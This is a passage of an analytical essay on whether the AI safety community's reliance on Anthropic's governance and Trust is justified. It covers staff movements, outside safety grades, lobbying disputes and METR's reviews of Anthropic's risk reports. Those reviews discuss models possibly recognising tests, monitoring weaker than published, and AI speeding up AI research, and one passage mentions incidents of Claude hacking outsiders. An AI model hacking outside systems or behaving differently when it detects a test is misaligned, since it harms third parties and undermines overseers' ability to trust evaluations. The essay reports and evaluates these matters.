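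DeepMind, which had no boardroom crisis, lost more engineers to Anthropic, relative to those it gained from Anthropic, than OpenAI did. This suggests that OpenAI's crisis was not the main reason engineers chose Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire's researchers said some of the movement was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving staff, but that they still found its scale striking.

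The sizes of the companies also affect the ratio. Suppose one laboratory employs 3,000 people and another 1,000, and each loses 1% of its staff to the other in a year. Thirty people move one way and ten the other, a ratio of three to one, although the staff of both are equally willing to switch. If SignalFire counted moves without adjusting for size, part of the eight-to-one ratio comes from the difference in size, though probably not all of it.

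SignalFire also measured how many employees stayed:

| Company | Still there two years after being hired | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

TechRepublic reported that the two-year retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. For anyone hired before November 2021, the two years ended before OpenAI's board fired Altman. OpenAI's lower retention therefore partly reflects departures that the crisis could not have caused. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI hired almost as many engineers for each one it lost as Anthropic did.

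SignalFire studied engineers, most of whom do not work on safety. Pay, interesting work and the chance of getting rich from a fast-growing company could explain their choices, whatever they thought of the Trust.

The number of safety papers each company publishes is more relevant. Zach Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of the Trust, compiled a list of the companies' technical safety research for his project AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, extended the list to May 2026 and published the counts in its latest safety report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

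| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Anthropic pulled ahead of OpenAI in safety papers in 2025, after Leike and his colleagues had time to publish there. OpenAI's best year was 2024, the year it dissolved their team, perhaps because papers take months to appear. The counts are a rough guide, because companies choose what to publish and Anthropic was growing fast. But they are consistent with a real shift of safety research towards Anthropic that began well after the crisis.

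### How outside experts graded the companies

No published survey appears to have asked the safety community how much it trusted each laboratory, before or after the crisis. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the nearest equivalent. It surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019, before Anthropic existed, about their trust in companies and public bodies. The respondents had published at two leading conferences and were not chosen for an interest in safety.

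Polling the community would also be hard, because people disagree about who belongs to it. When the organisers of one gathering polled their guests on AI risk, a critic objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing their outlook. The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the field's thinking.

The best substitute is a set of grades from expert panels. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, starting with the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), followed by *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Panels of six to eight academics and campaigners grade each company from A to F in six areas, including governance and existential safety (plans to keep very powerful AI under human control).

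| Edition | Governance: Anthropic | Governance: OpenAI | Governance: DeepMind | Existential safety: Anthropic | Existential safety: OpenAI | Existential safety: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C+ | D+ | D+ | D+ | D- | D |
| July 2025 | A- | C- | D | D | F | D- |
| December 2025 | B- | C+ | C- | D | D | D |
| July 2026 | B | C | C- | D+ | D+ | D |

Anthropic has led on governance in every edition. Four panellists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, served on all four panels, so changes in the panel do not explain the lead. But the first edition came 13 months after the crisis, so the grades cannot show whether the crisis changed anyone's mind. That edition praised both Anthropic's current structure and OpenAI's original one as promising, which suggests that its reviewers still saw merit in the design that failed in November 2023.

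The size of Anthropic's lead has varied. On the institute's scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0, the lead over OpenAI went from 1.0 to 2.0, then to 0.4 and back to 1.0. Some of this movement probably has little to do with the companies, because the July 2025 governance grade also covered lobbying, which the institute later moved to another area.

By 2026 only one of the four governance indicators covered company structure, and the other three covered whistleblowing. Reviewers could weight the four as they liked, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the Trust contributed to Anthropic's B. The evidence reviewers received about structure was also weak. It repeated the 2025 entry, relied on Anthropic's own announcements, and described a Trust with five trustees. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, the Trust had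 three trustees, and its directors had just lost their majority on the board.

Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10 on whistleblowing policy, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Anthropic scored zero and OpenAI ten on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The institute gives a zero when it finds no information, so Anthropic may have an unpublished arrangement. Sutskever's complaint was about a senior executive, Altman, and a separate channel for such complaints would help trustees who depend on insiders for warnings.

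The panel's preference for Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of confidence in the Trust. One reviewer also judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On existential safety, the area closest to the community's main concern, Anthropic and OpenAI now have the same poor grade.

AI Lab Watch (2025) ranked the companies similarly in July 2025, giving Anthropic 27%, DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, mostly for how they tested models, shared information and supported research. Its scorecard had no category for corporate governance, so Stein-Perlman, who had doubted the Trust for more than a year, could rank Anthropic first without crediting it for the Trust.

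### What career advisers and funders did

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, runs a job board that many people use to enter AI safety. In February 2024, three months after the crisis, it still said publicly that a job at a leading AI laboratory, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. By the summer, the only OpenAI jobs it listed were in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. The person who ran the board said this was because of reduced confidence in OpenAI, and that they had "tightened up" the listings after news stories about the company that spring.

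Critics wanted the job board to drop OpenAI altogether. One argued online that the company had broken its promise to give the superalignment team 20% of its computing power and had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. The job board's manager replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that even a reckless company should have good people guarding its models from theft. Another critic thought the listing would act as an endorsement anyway. This critic argued that anyone able to do useful safety work at OpenAI would already know it was hiring, so the listing would mainly persuade undecided people to apply.

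Anthropic faced no comparable restriction, but its listings on 80,000 Hours carried a note, as DeepMind's and OpenAI's did, linking to an article on the arguments for and against working at an AI company. The critic who wanted OpenAI removed also thought the board should not advertise Anthropic's jobs, though the case was "somewhat less clear". Another critic had complained to 80,000 Hours about listing either OpenAI or Anthropic, arguing that both were fuelling a race.

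80,000 Hours was not entirely independent of Anthropic, because at that time it was still legally part of Effective Ventures, the foundation Robinson was running when he became a trustee. This connection makes the lighter treatment a little less persuasive as an outside opinion, though it does not show that anyone favoured Anthropic.

The distinction between the companies may matter less now. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) announced that the job board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It gave the speed of AI progress as the reason and cited models from both Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. In 2026 effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a job running AI safety grants at the OpenAI Foundation, paying $220,000 to $300,000 a year.

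Large funders have left less of a record. None appears to have published a comparison of the two companies as employers for safety researchers. Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic, but this is weak evidence of a funder's endorsement because he is married to its president. Organisations that train researchers deal with both companies. MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, has run a joint stream with mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million to a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created.

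Researchers outside the AI companies depend on Anthropic in practical ways. It pays and mentors research fellows for four months at a time, and gives other researchers free credits, usually worth $1,000, to use its models. OpenAI offers similar credits.

This dependence could soon become much larger. Safety-minded donors helped fund Anthropic in 2021, and its founders may now fund AI safety themselves. If 1% of the wealth they have pledged to donate went to the field, it would receive about $1.1 billion at the listing price. By comparison, DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The founders have not promised the field a specific share, but people who hope for funding already have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

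### How much the crisis had to do with it

Leike resigned six months after the board fired Altman, but he described a decline over several years. In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI made the promise about computing power that it later broke. Researchers who needed computing power for their work would have had good reason to leave even if the board had never fired Altman.

The crisis may have made matters worse for the superalignment team. Sutskever, its joint head, had failed to oust the chief executive and lost his board seat, which left the team badly placed to demand more resources. Leike did not give this as his reason for leaving. It is an inference from the sequence of events, but it is the most plausible way the crisis contributed to his departure.

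The board crisis also damaged trust in OpenAI once more people learned what had happened. Silicon Republic noted that Helen Toner, a former director, had spoken about the reasons for the firing in the same week that Leike joined Anthropic. The critic who wanted OpenAI off the 80,000 Hours job board cited her description of Altman misleading the board as one of several grounds, alongside the broken promise and the agreements that silenced former staff. Those other revelations came out in May 2024 and better explain why 80,000 Hours changed its listings that summer and not in the winter after the crisis.

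All of this is evidence about OpenAI. A person can lose faith in one company and choose another because it has better computing resources or employs their friends. Neither Leike nor Schulman gave the Trust or Anthropic's legal status as a reason for joining. The manager of the job board had argued that it can be worth taking a job at an organisation even if one disagrees with its mission, and the same argument applies to Anthropic. Some people in the community may work there because they trust it, and others because they want someone careful there if it goes wrong. Counting moves cannot distinguish the two groups. Other members of the community have publicly attacked Anthropic's trustworthiness.

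OpenAI approached Dario Amodei during the crisis, which suggests that at least one of its directors already thought well of him. So the crisis probably strengthened an existing preference for Anthropic among some safety researchers, mostly by making OpenAI look worse.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, became one of Anthropic's first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so his career fits badly with any simple account of a community changing sides.

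## The case that reliance on Anthropic was misplaced

Most complaints about Anthropic from within the safety community concern conduct, such as promises that the company's leaders dropped. The rest concern structure, specifically whether anybody could have stopped the leaders. Bad conduct by management is a reason to want strong trustees, but it counts against the Trust only if the trustees knew about it and had the power to act. The Trust had not yet elected any directors when the earliest of these disputes began in March 2024.

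The broadest version of the case is a long essay that circulated online in late 2025. The essay argues that Anthropic will stay untrustworthy unless it changes its governance, and urges the company's employees to demand answers. Much of it draws on public documents, but several new claims come from unnamed sources, so readers cannot check them.

### What early backers thought Anthropic had promised

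Anthropic's founders wanted very capable models for safety research because some dangers might not appear in weaker ones, but they also wanted to avoid speeding up a race. In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly once the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

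Some people understood the policy to be firmer than that. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in 2021, came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, the level of the most capable models. The essay reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which was also an early investor, had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who discussed the matter with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, so that it would stay in the race without driving it.

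The first two generations of Claude fitted that description, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus did not fit it. Anthropic announced in March 2024 that the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks.

Several Anthropic employees, asked about this at a social event, said restraint had never been an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods for flaws, gave a better answer the month Opus came out. He said the company had replaced its case-by-case caution about releases with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP".

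Hubinger's answer makes sense, because outsiders can hold a company to a written policy more easily than to somebody's memory of a conversation. But Anthropic never announced that the earlier understanding had lapsed. In February 2026 it also dropped the new policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which gave anyone who had accepted Hubinger's answer in 2024 reason to feel let down a second time. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon".

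Nobody has produced a written promise not to push the frontier, so Amodei may have spoken loosely to people who heard what they hoped to hear. Even this most charitable explanation is uncomfortable, because at least two people independently came away with much the same idea, and a founder raising money to build something he considers dangerous ought to notice what his investors think they are funding.

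Amodei now openly defends competing at the frontier. In October 2026 he wrote that a company trying to raise the industry's standards is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. He also said Anthropic had held this strategy for many years. Both statements can be true, but they don't establish when he decided that releasing second-best models was not enough.

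### Agreements that former staff could not mention

OpenAI withdrew its agreements silencing former staff in May 2024, after they became public. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had similar terms, which barred people from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed not to. Anthropic did not address these terms publicly until July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disclosed them.

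Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had recognised that the clauses conflicted with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to mention it, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called this a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen clearly required signers to keep quiet. Neel Nanda, a researcher, confirmed that his own agreement was very explicit, and said Anthropic had since released him from it.

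The remedy was good. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns, and the company's scaling policy now contains a similar promise. At least one employee who left recently has spoken freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and complained publicly that both companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

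McCandlish's use of "unclear" is harder to defend. He may have relied on a colleague's summary and never read the clauses, which would make the statement careless rather than dishonest. But he was answering people who had the documents, about a practice that had embarrassed OpenAI two months earlier, so he should have checked.

The agreements also created a small structural weakness, because the trustees depend on insiders for warnings and somebody who had promised not to criticise Anthropic might have hesitated to approach them.

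### The ties to effective altruism

The complaint about effective altruism dates from March 2025, when Daniela Amodei said in a Wired profile of Anthropic that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. A critic answered online that Anthropic was not being "consistently candid" about its connection to the movement, borrowing the phrase OpenAI's board had used about Altman.

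There was strong evidence that Anthropic was closely connected to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, and her brother Dario was an early signer of a pledge, popular in the movement, to give away a tenth of one's income. Much of the company's early money also came from the movement's donors.

Amodei's defenders could fairly say that people may choose their own labels. Many people who share the movement's ideas stopped using its name after Bankman-Fried's fraud, and she did not deny knowing its members. Members of the safety community would presumably want leaders who are quietly influenced by effective altruism, so their complaint is really about candour. A company that plays down an awkward association to a magazine may also play down awkward facts to its trustees, but one interview is weak evidence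 for that.

### Lobbying, and Amodei's defence of his record

The essay's accusation that Anthropic undermined regulation was better supported. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue companies whose precautions fell short. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It also opposed creating an agency with the power to set and enforce safety rules, arguing that nobody yet knew what best practice was.

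Some of Anthropic's proposed amendments touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, called this "a cynical procedural move". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company was trying to refocus the bill on the safety of the most advanced models.

By the essay's count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three more. Anthropic then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter without formally supporting the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The essay accepts that the letter did more good than silence would have, and that other AI companies behaved worse.

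The same argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine of Anthropic's recent actions that he thought were at odds with its claims about safety. Amodei himself replied. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the exchange.

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation. It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden much of state law. He defended two others, the rewritten scaling policy and a weaker set of rules that Anthropic had adopted alongside it, as necessary for flexibility. He considered the remaining four, including about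 $500 billion of deals for computing power, to be ordinary business.

He then offered his own list. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had built strict filters against biological misuse, delayed Mythos, refused the Pentagon's terms, supported limits on chip exports and declined to sell to companies based in China. He argued that these choices had cost Anthropic a lot of money and outweighed Calvin's list.

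Mowshowitz agreed that the downsides were substantial, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. He concluded that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

The two lists don't settle much because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors, a comparison the essay had conceded, while Calvin was comparing it with what it had led people to expect. A researcher choosing between job offers needs the first comparison. Someone deciding whether Anthropic can go without outside regulation needs the second, and on that question the critics have the stronger argument.

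### The statement of 18 November 2026

The best-known attack on Anthropic's safety reputation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came the day before the company's shares began trading. It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It said Anthropic used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

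The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and published its grounds separately. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), it objected that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself while presenting it to stock market investors as a core advantage. It also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described it as joining a coalition, but its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said it had led the effort.

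About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Those from the safety community included Tegmark, the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

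The signers also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible. George Hotz, a programmer who runs an AI hardware company, signed too, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

The phrase "self-serving regulation" shows how the signatories could all sign the same statement. A safety researcher can take it to mean laws that Anthropic has watered down, while an accelerationist can take it to mean strict laws that Anthropic wants because they would burden smaller rivals. These complaints are nearly opposite, so the number of signatures measures dislike of Anthropic among several groups, only one of which worries that the company isn't careful enough. Roughly a quarter of the 92 people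 the site listed by name work mainly on AI risk.

Many of that quarter had never relied on Anthropic. They include the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the heads of other groups that oppose the AI race. Their signatures are not evidence that the community has lost confidence since 2023. The signatures of Hendrycks and Irving are stronger evidence, because both are the sort of technical researchers who might have been expected to prefer Anthropic to its rivals.

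Signers of the statement could also prefer Anthropic to its rivals. Tegmark's institute has always graded Anthropic above its main rivals on governance. The signers noted that rivals were racing too, and singled out Anthropic because it alone built its reputation on safety.

Amodei had answered most of the charges three weeks earlier, in his reply to Calvin. His answer to the central one, about the race to build self-improving AI, is the "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier can show that safer practices are possible and so push its competitors to adopt them. This has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published scaling policies after Anthropic did. But by the same reasoning, when the company that set the example gives up its promise to pause, its competitors lose a reason to make one.

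The statement is a judgement on what Anthropic has done and does not mention the Trust, the board or the founders' votes. People who fully accept it could still disagree about whether the trustees can change the company's conduct.

### Whether the trustees could have stopped the leaders

The essay of late 2025 argued that the Trust could look sound on paper and still not matter, because outside pressure works through management's decisions, such as where to put data centres, which governments to serve and which laws to oppose. A company that expects to raise more money has a reason to make these decisions in ways its investors like.

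The author's best example concerns Amazon. SB 1047 would have made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. The author wrote that Anthropic lobbied hard against this rule, which affected Amazon but hardly affected Anthropic. If the account is right, Amazon got something valuable without a vote, a board seat or any open threat. But the author inferred the motive from who stood to benefit, and Anthropic had objected to many parts of the bill, including some of no particular interest to Amazon.

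The essay also raised the concern that a private contract with investors might prevent the Trust's directors from firing the chief executive. This was reasonable in 2025, when the charter still had its 61% rule for some board decisions, but Anthropic dropped that rule before its listing. The founders and employees, who can probably change the Trust together, are now the larger obstacle, which the essay did not anticipate.

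In May 2025, according to the author, someone told members of the board and the Trust of a concern that Anthropic planned to join other companies in weakening or killing the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI. The Trust depends on warnings like this. Two months later Anthropic announced that it would sign the code. The trustees may have influenced that decision, the concern may have been exaggerated, or Anthropic may have got the changes it wanted. Public information doesn't settle the question. If the trustees did intervene, they have never been able to claim credit for it.

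Some people familiar with the leaders' thinking told the author that breaches of the scaling policy would not matter much, because the leaders did not base their decisions on its wording. If anyone could confirm this, it would be the most damaging claim in the essay, because the trustees' rights over models come almost entirely from that policy.

Another essay published in 2025 described Anthropic's leading researchers as moderate accelerationists, people who talked about danger but kept making AI more powerful. Their time at OpenAI lends this some support. The journalist Karen Hao reported that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on all ten thousand specialised chips that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when many university researchers shared a single one. He argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them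 immediately. Gwern later heard him describe almost the same policy for Anthropic, so the company's approach may owe less to a break with OpenAI than its admirers assumed.

The founders could answer that someone else would soon have built such models anyway, and that understanding them early was worth the drawbacks. The first claim is hard to test, because GPT-3 led many other companies to try building them.

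The most useful reply to the accelerationism charge was about the Trust and came from a commenter who knew Anthropic's procedures well, apparently an employee. The commenter wrote that the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. The commenter trusted the current leaders but thought it extremely important to have a binding mechanism to stop the balance from tipping towards shareholders over time. The Trust was a backstop for that purpose, and the commenter had seen no problems with it.

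The critic welcomed these details but was not reassured. The board then consisted of the Amodei siblings and three technology executives, and the critic saw nobody on it who would fire Dario Amodei after a clear safety failure, as Toner had been willing to fire Altman. The critic still thought this oversight was better than none.

Both had a point. Reports sent before a release give trustees time to object, which OpenAI's investors and staff did not have because the board announced its decision without warning. The executives on Anthropic's board might also be more willing to act than the critic supposed, because a director does not need a background in AI safety to respond to a clear warning. But how clear the warning is depends on the quality of Anthropic's reports.

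### METR's review of the risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined those reports more closely than any other outsider. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

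Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It concludes that the risk is low. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

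METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion. But its reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

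These findings are consistent with each other, because a model that can't do much damage is safe enough whatever it is inclined to do. But models lose that kind of safety as they improve, and Anthropic improves them every few months. METR (2026) had already made a related criticism in March, when it disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report mainly about how sensitive the company's tests for misalignment were.

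METR described the October review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out any passage. It did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during the company's review. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a harsh judgement come out a month before it sold shares to the public.

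Anthropic was less open in November, when METR looked at how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This gives some weight to the November statement signers' fears about self-improving AI. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for this work, then blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained, in a statement quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

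METR's objection bears most directly on the Trust. The trustees' veto over certain risk reports is only as good as their ability to spot a weak argument, and even an honest report can mislead them. In August Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its automated filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it had to revise an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Trustees who had read the earlier rating could not have known that it was too favourable.

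The trustees can at least use their rights to information and outside reviews, but they would still need help interpreting what they received. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant.
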